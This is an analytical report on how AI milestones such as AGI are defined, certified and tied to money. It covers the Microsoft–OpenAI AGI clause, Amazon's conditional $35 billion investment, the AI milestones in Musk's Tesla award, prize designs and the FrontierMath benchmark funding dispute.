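The license to 2032 was the largest change, because it included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In 2019 OpenAI had withheld AGI from Microsoft. The research methods that Microsoft could lose were also narrowly defined. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models' architecture (their design) and weights (the numbers they learn in training), and to the code for running and fine-tuning them.

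OpenAI still had a lot to gain from declaring AGI, because a verified declaration would end the revenue share. But the agreement also gave OpenAI a reason to wait. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. As the companies described it, this condition applied only until a declaration, so declaring AGI might have freed one of OpenAI's largest competitors from a restriction.

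Fortune initially judged that Microsoft had won significant concessions. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies and release certain models with open weights.

On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company had published that definition.

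### April 2026: fixed dates

Two months later the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI announced that under the agreement of April 27, its payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* put the percentage at 20% and said the companies had not specified the cap.

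Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, and Willison both interpreted the new terms as the end of the AGI clause.

Microsoft's exclusive rights ended without OpenAI having to convince a panel that it had built AGI. Microsoft no longer faced the risk that a declaration of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to it early, although the cap might. Judging by the announced terms, neither company's payments depended any longer on who defined AGI or how.

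### September 2026: "Welcome to the AGI era"

Four months after the clause ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI had probably arrived. At a September 3 briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said "I think it might be about this model" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide for themselves.

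A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to The New Stack, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

OpenAI's own position is less clear. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the AGI era* that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. But OpenAI opened its launch post by introducing Astra as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world, without calling it AGI. The host of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* found the announcement "very matter of fact" and noticed how many practical uses it listed. There is no public sign that OpenAI's board voted on the question, as it presumably would have under the old clause. OpenAI's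 president thinks the company has reached AGI, but OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared it.

It is also unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. Franzen presented the remarks alongside the charter's definition, which emphasizes economically valuable work. But in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could meet that definition and still do badly at most paid work if it lacked the autonomy to finish a job.

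In the Stratechery interview, held before the launch, Brockman suggested a third approach, which is to ask whether a system behaves as people would expect of "a real AI", for example by learning from its users and adapting to their needs. Brockman also expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to "cross most people's AGI threshold". Under this approach, whether a system counts as AGI depends on public opinion, which could be measured with a survey but not by testing the model. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

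The evidence was incomplete if the standard was the charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI's launch results showed clear progress in using computers, which many office jobs require. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the results did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. Such benchmarks are the most relevant to the charter's definition.

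AGI Society, an organization of AGI researchers, published the most systematic response a week after the launch. It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. They include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many human jobs a machine can do, is closer to the charter. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

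The results were mixed. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 57.2% (with tools) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

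The society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra had only helped to formalize and check. The 2019 contract referred to "a system", so OpenAI might have had to show that either Astra or the internal model behind the proof met the whole definition alone.

After the clause ended, OpenAI still had a financial interest in whether people believed it had built AGI. That belief could help it attract customers, staff and investors, and its competitors Anthropic, Meta and Google had all announced model updates that same week. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a possible share listing at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. If it lists, investors' beliefs about AGI could affect its share price and therefore the value of Microsoft's stake. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using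 it.

OpenAI treated another milestone, the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, much more formally. It slowed Astra's release to do more testing once it thought the model might reach that level, and later designated Astra as the first of its models to do so. This milestone affected what OpenAI could release and to whom, while by September the AGI milestone had no such consequences.

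### A safeguard or a bargaining tool?

Some people have understood the clause as protecting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, by preventing an investor from controlling AGI. Others have seen it as a bargaining tool that OpenAI used to get better terms from Microsoft.

The 2019 terms fit the first reading well. OpenAI had already written the definition, it told the public that it was licensing only pre-AGI technology, and it left the decision to a nonprofit board. Willison quotes a 2023 fantasy by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, says goodbye and goes back to serving humanity. The investors complain but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to these terms. Levine was joking, but a safeguard of this kind would have to work much as he described.

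The AGI clause would also have needed a board strong enough to invoke it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but within five days he had returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came from interpersonal tensions the company had failed to address. Whatever the cause, a board that could not enforce its dismissal of the chief executive might have struggled to cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor and the supplier of most of its computing power.

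Later versions of the clause are harder to explain as safeguards. A threshold based on investors' maximum returns protects the investors, at least until someone can show that the company can pay them. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models after AGI. If the purpose of the clause was to keep one investor from having AGI, OpenAI had largely given that up six months before the clause ended.

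A defender of OpenAI could answer that the mission also needs money. On this view, the nonprofit gave up a right it might never have been able to enforce in exchange for a company that it still controlled and that could pay for the research. This is a reasonable defense of the trade, but anyone who makes it accepts that OpenAI was bargaining with the clause.

The clause could be valuable in a negotiation even if OpenAI never intended to use it. Suppose the rights Microsoft would lose at AGI are worth $40 billion to Microsoft, but recovering them is worth only $24 billion to OpenAI, which would have to spend heavily on replacing Microsoft's services. Suppose also that both companies see a 25% chance of an AGI declaration that stands. The clause then costs Microsoft $10 billion on average and is worth $6 billion to OpenAI. If Microsoft offers concessions worth $8 billion in return for deleting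 it, each company gains $2 billion, even if their expectations about when AGI will arrive stay the same.

This may help explain the timing of OpenAI's statements about AGI. While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a large financial reason to declare AGI but never formally did so. Its president announced the AGI era only after the payments had stopped depending on a declaration. If OpenAI had acted only on its financial interest, it should have been more eager to declare AGI before April 2026 than after.

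There are at least three explanations, and all may be partly right. OpenAI may have had nothing good enough to declare. The models it was selling in April were far less capable than Astra, and a panel would probably have rejected them. OpenAI may also have been unwilling to start a legal fight with a company it depended on. Both companies seem to have preferred negotiating to suing. When OpenAI made its deal with Amazon, Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. Finally, a formal declaration under the clause might have failed, a risk that an informal remark in September did not carry. Brockman's reply about the contractual trigger fits this last explanation best, because it suggests that OpenAI saw little point in a formal declaration once no payment depended on one.

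On balance, the clause probably began as a sincere but vague safeguard, and by 2025 it was used mainly in bargaining. The evidence for its use in bargaining is stronger because it comes from terms the companies published, while the claim about its origin depends on what people at OpenAI intended in 2019.

The public record has large gaps. The 2023 terms are known mainly from press reports, and the companies have published only summaries of the later agreements. No public source establishes whether OpenAI's board ever considered declaring AGI, or who decided to hold back the "Five Levels" paper and why. Musk's lawsuit might have filled some of these gaps, but it was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that AGI was central to Musk's claims but was not discussed directly. The judge told the jury that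 "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail. The clause ended before any court or panel had to apply it to a real system, so nobody knows whether a declaration would have survived a challenge under any of its definitions.

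## Investments, executive pay and prizes that depend on AI milestones

The AGI clause would have ended payments once a milestone was reached. More often, reaching a milestone triggers a payment, as when an investor releases money, an executive earns shares or a sponsor awards a prize.

Suppose a contract requires an investor to pay a lab $1 billion once the lab's model can do a junior accountant's work. The lab gathers evidence, perhaps by running the model on a hundred sets of accounts, and someone certifies that the evidence meets the condition. The investor must then pay by a deadline, and a court or arbitrator settles any dispute.

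Self-interest can affect every step. The lab can pick easy accounts, and the investor can quibble with the results to keep its money for another year. The payment deadline also matters, because an investor given only a week may have to pay before it can check the claim.

### Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion at the end of March and the other $35 billion under a separate letter, which appears with some passages removed in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a report to the US securities regulator. Amazon could come to buy the $35 billion of shares in three ways:

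- Before OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, Amazon could buy some or all of the shares whenever it chose.
- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving notice of it.
- If OpenAI gave notice of a US listing, Amazon had to buy them four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration document, whichever came later.

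The commitment would expire on December 31, 2028, or sooner if the two companies ended a separate collaboration agreement, which they have not published.

Amazon withheld the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event. In its summary of the letter, Amazon mentions only OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". GeekWire pointed out that Amazon also withheld the events that could cancel its obligation and the definition of a material breach.

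OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of meeting the milestone, and Amazon then had five more to pay, so $35 billion could change hands within seven business days. The published text provides no outside check on whether OpenAI had met the milestone. One of OpenAI's top two executives had to sign a certificate before each purchase, but it covered OpenAI's statements about itself and its performance of the contract, not the milestone. The missing definition could name an independent judge. But seven business days is very little time to assess a claim of AGI, so a judge would help only if the milestone counted as met once the judge had ruled that it was.

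If Amazon had refused to pay, OpenAI could have asked a court to order the purchase. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against whoever drafted it, but the letter rules this out by treating both companies as its drafters.

The fixed share price, about $687.69, also affects who would have gained from the milestone. If OpenAI's shares rose by half, Amazon's $35 billion would buy shares worth $52.5 billion, and Amazon would want them whether or not OpenAI had met any milestone. If the shares fell by 40%, Amazon's money would buy shares worth only $21 billion. Amazon would rather let the commitment expire, but OpenAI would have an incentive to report a Mandatory Funding Event, because Amazon would then pay $14 billion more than the shares were worth. The conflict of interest would therefore be worst after a sharp fall in OpenAI's value, and a milestone reported then would deserve more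 suspicion than one reported after a sharp rise.

OpenAI would have had some reason to report the event in good times too, because Amazon could otherwise have kept its right to buy at the old price until 2028 while OpenAI waited for cash it wanted to spend on computing.

#### Was the milestone AGI?

Two days before the deal, The Information reported that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a listing. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed the report but noted that the companies were still negotiating the terms. The final letter does contain a listing trigger, which makes the reported AGI condition more credible but doesn't confirm it.

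Sam Altman's comments on the morning of the announcement do not rule out a payment in the Amazon deal that starts when AGI is reached. He told CNBC (2026) that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a signal that the deal had no AGI clause. But the interviewer had just asked about "AGI term limits" like Microsoft's, and Altman's answer fits that narrower question.

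Amazon said in the announcement that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". This timing suggests that Amazon was probably not waiting for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. It may have expected a listing or an easier milestone, or may already have planned to buy early. However, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI thought of AGI as "a near term thing now" and that people define it in different ways. An AGI milestone with a definition that was easy to meet would fit everything the two companies said in public.

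#### Why did Amazon pay?

Amazon finished paying within five months. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed on July 31 that it had invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

A planned listing is an unlikely reason. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the regulator confidential paperwork in June, but said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while". Under the letter, Amazon's obligation to buy would also have required a public filing.

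Amazon may simply have wanted the shares. Paying in two parts fits this explanation, because Amazon could voluntarily buy any amount, while a Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares. But the letter also allowed a partial purchase when the law temporarily prevented a full one, and regulators might well have wanted to review an investment this large. Amazon could also have bought the first part by choice and the second because OpenAI had met the milestone.

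The completed payment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI reached the milestone, or that the milestone had anything to do with AGI. Amazon had already paid in full when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, so his remark could not have released any of the $35 billion.

#### The cost of a secret milestone

Amazon justified the omissions by saying that the missing information was not material and was of a kind it treats as confidential. This is defensible as far as Amazon's own shareholders are concerned, since they knew the most Amazon could have to pay and the latest date the payment could fall due.

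People who rely on OpenAI's statements about its technology are in a worse position. If OpenAI had announced in June that its models could do the work of a research assistant, a customer, a regulator or a smaller investor would have had no way to find out whether $35 billion depended on that statement. Outsiders also can't run the usual checks on a redefinition, because they have neither the old wording nor the new. The letter allowed the two companies to amend or waive any term by written agreement, even retroactively, so they could have relaxed the milestone after OpenAI missed it.

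Some secrecy is reasonable, because a technical milestone might reveal to competitors what OpenAI expected to build next, and a financial one might reveal its forecasts. Amazon could read the definition and, with its own money at risk, had good reason to challenge a weak claim, at least while it preferred to keep the money. But the companies could have published the type of milestone, who would certify it and, afterwards, whether OpenAI had met it, without revealing their plans.

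SoftBank and Nvidia avoided most of these problems in the same funding round, if the plans Reuters described went ahead. Each planned to invest $30 billion in three installments, and the report mentioned no milestone for either.

### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

Tesla, the electric-car maker, published its milestones in detail. In November 2025 its shareholders approved an award of up to 423,743,904 shares to Elon Musk, its chief executive. Of the votes cast for or against the award, about 77% were in favor. The signed agreement is attached to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025).

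The award has twelve equal parts. To earn the first, Musk must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of twelve operational milestones. The second requires $2.5 trillion and any two milestones, and the requirements keep rising until the last part, which requires $8.5 trillion and all twelve. Eight milestones are levels of profit, and a ninth is the delivery of 20 million vehicles. The other three depend on AI, and all three have generous definitions. Tesla calls its driving software Full Self-Driving, or "FSD".

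| Milestone | What counts | What a loose reading could admit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million Bots delivered | Any robot or other mobile physical product that uses AI and that Tesla makes or has made for it, except vehicles | Robot vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and toys |
| 1 million Robotaxis in commercial operation | Vehicles that use FSD to offer transport without a human driver in the vehicle, on average over three months | Cars that serve a few streets, carry few passengers or rely on remote operators |
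| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | Paid access to a system with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", on average over three months | Driver assistance that needs constant supervision, and subscriptions that nobody uses |

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is the only Bot the agreement names, and most shareholders probably had something like it in mind. But the definition doesn't require a Bot to do useful work or sell for a minimum price. If Tesla spent $30 each on a million toy robots that used a little AI to roll around a living room, it could meet the milestone for $30 million. One part of Musk's award would be worth about $9.4 billion at a share price of $600, after subtracting the $334.09 that each share was worth when Tesla granted it. A Bot counts as delivered when control of it first passes to a third party. The definition excludes only Tesla's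 subsidiaries as buyers, so sales to another of Musk's companies would apparently count.

The word "active" in the subscription milestone is misleading. A customer who pays once for indefinite access counts as a subscriber, even if they never turn the software on. Free trials don't count, but someone with two subscriptions counts twice. A single car can also count toward the vehicle, subscription and Robotaxi milestones if Tesla delivers it with a paid FSD subscription and it then works as a Robotaxi.

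Some of this breadth is sensible. The award lasts ten years, and nobody in 2025 could describe the robots that Tesla would be selling in 2034. A definition that required two legs and two hands might push engineers toward the wrong machine. The definitions also leave far less to judgment than the charter's definition of AGI does, because an auditor can count Robotaxis once everyone agrees on what one is.

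The market-value targets are a further safeguard. A million toys would earn Musk nothing unless Tesla's average value over both six months and thirty days also reached the required level, and investors would be unlikely to value Tesla at $2 trillion for making toys. But this safeguard is limited because a technology company's value depends heavily on expectations, so a claim to have a million working robots could itself raise the share price. The early parts of the award also accept any mix of milestones. At a market value of $3.5 trillion, Musk could earn four of the twelve parts, about 141 million shares, by meeting the vehicle milestone and the three AI milestones, without reaching any of the profit levels.

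Tesla reported in 2026 that it had delivered more than 10 million vehicles, over half the number it needs, and that its Robotaxi service had reached seven US cities. The service could still be far short of a million cars.

#### Who certifies the milestones

Musk earns nothing until Tesla's board or one of its committees certifies a milestone by a majority of the disinterested directors who vote. Texas law defines which directors count as disinterested. Tesla gives them "final authority to interpret, count and calculate" whether Musk has met the operational milestones, but they must act in good faith and in line with the award's intended objectives. The toy robots would probably fail to meet those objectives, though a cheap household robot that could do little more than fetch a drink would be a less clear case.

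Tesla's directors have two of the four powers described earlier, because the board adopted the milestone definitions and its disinterested members declare whether the milestones have been met. Tesla, which Musk runs, produces most of the evidence. The other shareholders bear the cost, because their share of the company shrinks as Musk's grows.

Disinterested directors have no direct financial stake in the award, but they may have other reasons to be generous. Some shareholders who opposed the award argued that most of the board had close ties to Musk. Certifying a milestone also gives Musk shares that he can vote freely as soon as they are earned, including in elections of Tesla's directors, although he must wait until 2033 or 2035 to own them outright. A director who refused to certify a milestone would therefore deny Musk votes he could use at the next election. The full award would give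 him votes equal to about 17% of the number cast when shareholders voted on it in 2025.

A generous certification would also be hard to challenge. Musk has agreed to accept the directors' decisions as final, and he would have no reason to dispute a favorable one anyway. Other shareholders could try to sue on the company's behalf, but Tesla's bylaws require a 3% stake to do so, which would be $60 billion of stock at a market value of $2 trillion. At the meeting where they approved the award, shareholders rejected a proposal to repeal this requirement.

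Once Tesla's directors certify that Musk has met a milestone, it is "forever deemed achieved", even if the company withdraws every Robotaxi the following month.

#### Excuses for missed milestones

Musk can also be paid after missing milestones because of a "Covered Event", which the agreement defines as something outside Tesla's control that substantially harms its ability to reach one of the three AI milestones. Wars and natural disasters qualify, as do laws, enforcement policies and government inaction that restrict FSD, Bots or Robotaxis.

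Suppose several states ban driverless taxis in 2027 and Tesla has met only one operational milestone by late 2028. If its average market value over each of the past year, six months and thirty days exceeds $2.5 trillion, Musk becomes eligible for the second part of the award, which would normally require two milestones. The heading of this clause refers only to product goals, but the text excuses a shortfall in the "required number" of operational milestones, which include profit levels. A ban on Robotaxis might therefore excuse Tesla's failure to reach a profit milestone. The directors would have to decide whether the harm from the ban was substantial and which shortfall it excused.

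It is reasonable not to punish an executive for a pandemic, but a safety regulator may refuse to approve a driverless car because the car is defective. If regulators kept Tesla's software off the roads because it was unsafe, their decision would show that Musk had missed the milestone, but it would also be an argument for paying him anyway.

The agreement requires the directors to adjust the target if Tesla buys a company that already makes robots, so that the purchase does not make the target easier to reach.

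### What courts can do about milestone disputes

Amazon and OpenAI agreed to take any dispute to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate cases without juries. The court has a lot of experience with milestone payments, mostly from company sales with earn-outs, in which the buyer owes part of the price only if the business later reaches certain goals.

The buyer in an earn-out has a different conflict of interest from OpenAI's. It runs the acquired business and owes the seller more money if that business succeeds, so it can avoid paying by cutting the research budget, without misreporting anything.

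Sellers usually protect themselves with an efforts clause, which requires the buyer to pursue the milestone and specifies how much effort it must make. When Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019, it agreed to put as much effort into Auris's robots as into its own priority devices. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Johnson & Johnson had instead made Auris's main robot compete with an internal project and then combined the two. The court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

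The same month, the court ruled against the drug company Alexion, which had bought a smaller company called Syntimmune. Alexion dropped Syntimmune's main drug after AstraZeneca took over Alexion and looked for savings. Alexion's contract set a different standard, the effort that similar companies would typically make, and the court held that Alexion had not met it.

The choice of standard would matter in AI. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they disclose little about how they choose between projects, so a seller would struggle to prove what a typical AI company does. A comparison with the buyer's other projects is easier, since a court can order the buyer to hand over its records.

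Delaware law also implies a duty of good faith in every contract. Judges use it sparingly, mainly to fill gaps that the parties did not foresee. One of the Auris milestones required a particular type of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which later required a different route. The Court of Chancery used the implied duty to accept the other route as sufficient. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment but upheld most of the rest. The contract named the type of clearance, and the sellers could have bargained for an alternative.

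A contract that names an AI benchmark carries the same risk. It might promise payment for a score of 90% on one version of a test, which the test's publisher then replaces a year later. A lab that scored 95% on the harder replacement might get nothing if nobody could still run the original. A court might well hold that anyone signing an AI contract should expect benchmarks to be replaced.

Neither rule offers much protection against a premature claim. An efforts clause restrains a party that would prefer to miss the milestone, but OpenAI would normally have wanted to reach its own. The published parts of the letter to Amazon don't oblige OpenAI to try. If OpenAI had reported a Mandatory Funding Event too early, Amazon's best defense would have been the wording of the definition.

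The duty of good faith matters more when a contract leaves a decision to one party's discretion, because that party must then decide honestly. But requiring honesty gives little protection against a conflict of interest. A board that stands to gain billions from AGI may sincerely believe it has arrived, and a judge who finds the belief sincere may have no ground to overturn the decision.

### Prizes and grants

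The sponsor of a prize usually also writes the test, so the party that pays sets the standard, unlike when a lab that stands to gain declares its own success. The table compares three prize programs with the Amazon and Tesla arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the condition | Who decides whether it has been met | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's commitment | Amazon and OpenAI together | OpenAI gives notice, and a court settles disputes | Amazon |
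| Musk's award | Tesla's board, with shareholders' approval | Disinterested directors | Tesla's other shareholders, by dilution |
| ARC Prize | ARC Prize Foundation | The foundation, by running the entries | The foundation |
| Clay Millennium Prizes | Clay Mathematics Institute | Mathematicians generally, then the institute | The institute |
| DARPA's quantum program | DARPA | DARPA and its outside experts | The US government |

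The ARC Prize Foundation awards money for scores on its own puzzles. Its 2025 grand prize required a score of 85% on tasks that entrants had never seen. Entrants submitted programs that ran without internet access and within a fixed limit on computing, and winners had to publish their code. Entrants therefore could not report a false score or choose a favorable harness. The rules also excluded commercial models that run only on their developers' servers, so the contest did not measure what the most capable systems of the time could do.

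The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. It doesn't examine manuscripts that people send in. The author must first publish the solution in a suitable outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must have generally accepted the result. Only then does the institute consider an award. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute offered the prize in 2010. (Perelman turned it down.)

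Clay's two-year waiting period gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, and most of those checking gain nothing whether the proof is right or wrong. The rule works well because a proof stays the same while people check it. An AI model may not remain available for two years, since developers withdraw old models and change the software around them. A contract that copied the waiting period would have to require the lab to preserve the model and let outsiders run it. The wait would also be expensive for a lab that needed the money to train its next model, whereas a mathematician has usually finished the work before the prize is at stake.

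The closest public program for computing is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA is assessing whether any company can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. The companies choose their own designs. They describe the planned machine in the first stage and submit a detailed research plan in the second. In the third, DARPA's experts test whether the machine can be built and would work as promised.

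DARPA pays companies for work at each stage rather than only for a finished machine, so much less money depends on a single verdict. Several companies can pass, or none. Because a company must satisfy the experts before it moves to the next stage, they are likely to examine an exaggerated claim while relatively little money has been spent. The final criterion still leaves plenty of room for argument. If a quantum computer helped to design one valuable drug, whether it was worth its cost would depend on how much of the drug's value the experts credited to the computer.

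#### Does it help if the payer writes the test?

Letting the payer define a milestone removes the claimant's temptation to set an easy test and then pass it. But the payer may be tempted to set a test that is too hard, because it can save money when milestones go unmet. Johnson & Johnson, for example, saved money when milestones it had agreed to pay for went unmet. An investor that wrote its own definition of AGI could choose one that no system would satisfy before the investor's obligation expired.

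Whether the payer benefits from an accurate answer matters more. DARPA does, because the government could waste a lot of money preparing for quantum computers that never work, or be caught unprepared by ones that do. The Clay institute would embarrass itself by rewarding a false proof. Amazon's incentive would have depended on OpenAI's share price, ranging from indifference to wanting the milestone missed.

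Conflicts can also arise when the people who set a milestone are spending someone else's money. Tesla's board set the milestones for Musk's award on behalf of the shareholders, who bear its cost. The directors themselves lose little if the milestones are too easy, but they might lose Musk if the milestones are too hard.

A sponsor can reduce its incentive to reject valid claims by giving up the prize money in advance. For example, a foundation could put $10 million into a trust for the first system to pass a stated test, and require the trust to give the money to an unrelated charity if nobody wins. Refusing a valid claim would then save the foundation nothing. The foundation might even slightly prefer to pay, since a winner brings more publicity than an unclaimed prize.

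## Benchmarks written, funded or run by interested companies

Companies that sell AI models write many of the tests that people use to judge those models, and pay for others, whereas prize sponsors rarely enter their own contests. Usually no contract depends on the score, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, pointed out that topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and sometimes hire researchers.

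Four kinds of tie can give a company influence over a benchmark, and they affect different powers.

| Tie | Powers it affects |
| --- | --- |
| A developer writes the test | Choosing the definition and the test, plus the other two powers if the developer also runs the test and announces the score |
| A developer pays someone else to write the test | Choosing the test, and producing the evidence if the money buys a look at the questions |
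| The evaluator sells data or services to companies it ranks | Producing the evidence and declaring the result |
| The evaluator depends on developers for access to their models | Producing the evidence |

One organization can have several of these ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a mathematics benchmark with funding from OpenAI, accepted payment from xAI to test an xAI model, and receives some models from their developers before release.

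### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The problems had to stay secret to avoid contamination, in which a model is trained on the questions and answers and can later score well from memory. Epoch AI had the contributing mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email.

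On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, the first public sign of their connection. In January, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection either.

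Epoch AI then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI receives the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
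- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

OpenAI had therefore seen the answers to a test that its competitors could not see, run its own model on it, and controlled when the public would learn of the arrangement. People who read about the 25% score that December had little reason to doubt that the test was independent.

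Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized on LessWrong and said the contract had prevented the group from naming its funder. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying, but Epoch AI had told only some of them. He thought Epoch AI should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal.

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Several readers urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it. The promise also covered only training. A lab that never trains on a test can still run every experimental model on it and keep whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI has said it did not use FrontierMath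 to guide o3's development at all, which would rule this out, but outsiders can't check that either.

#### Was the holdout set a real safeguard?

Besiroglu wrote about the holdout set as if it already existed. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified o3's score. Glazer believed the score was genuine and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about it.

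The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought this naive. He argued that a lie ends a scientist's career if it is exposed, but in a winner-take-all market it only has to go undetected until the company has an unbeatable lead. Romer also pointed out that OpenAI would receive the holdout problems, though not the solutions, and could pay other mathematicians to solve them.

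Romer was right about this weakness but wrong to predict that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists innocent reasons why Epoch AI's results might differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but customers who expected the model that scored 25% did not get it.

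Epoch AI designed the holdout better when it added Tier 4, a set of harder problems. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withholds the questions and solutions to the other 20. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI compared the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on the two groups.

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds out the solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
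| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern, with five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved at least once coming from the held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI's access had given its models a large advantage, it should have shown up in these results.

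This comparison could easily miss a real advantage of five percentage points, because with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, luck alone will often produce a gap of seven or eight.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) concluded that this kind of deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far, given how OpenAI's models did on problems the company had not seen. The paper's complaint about fairness is stronger, because OpenAI could practise on the test and no competitor could.

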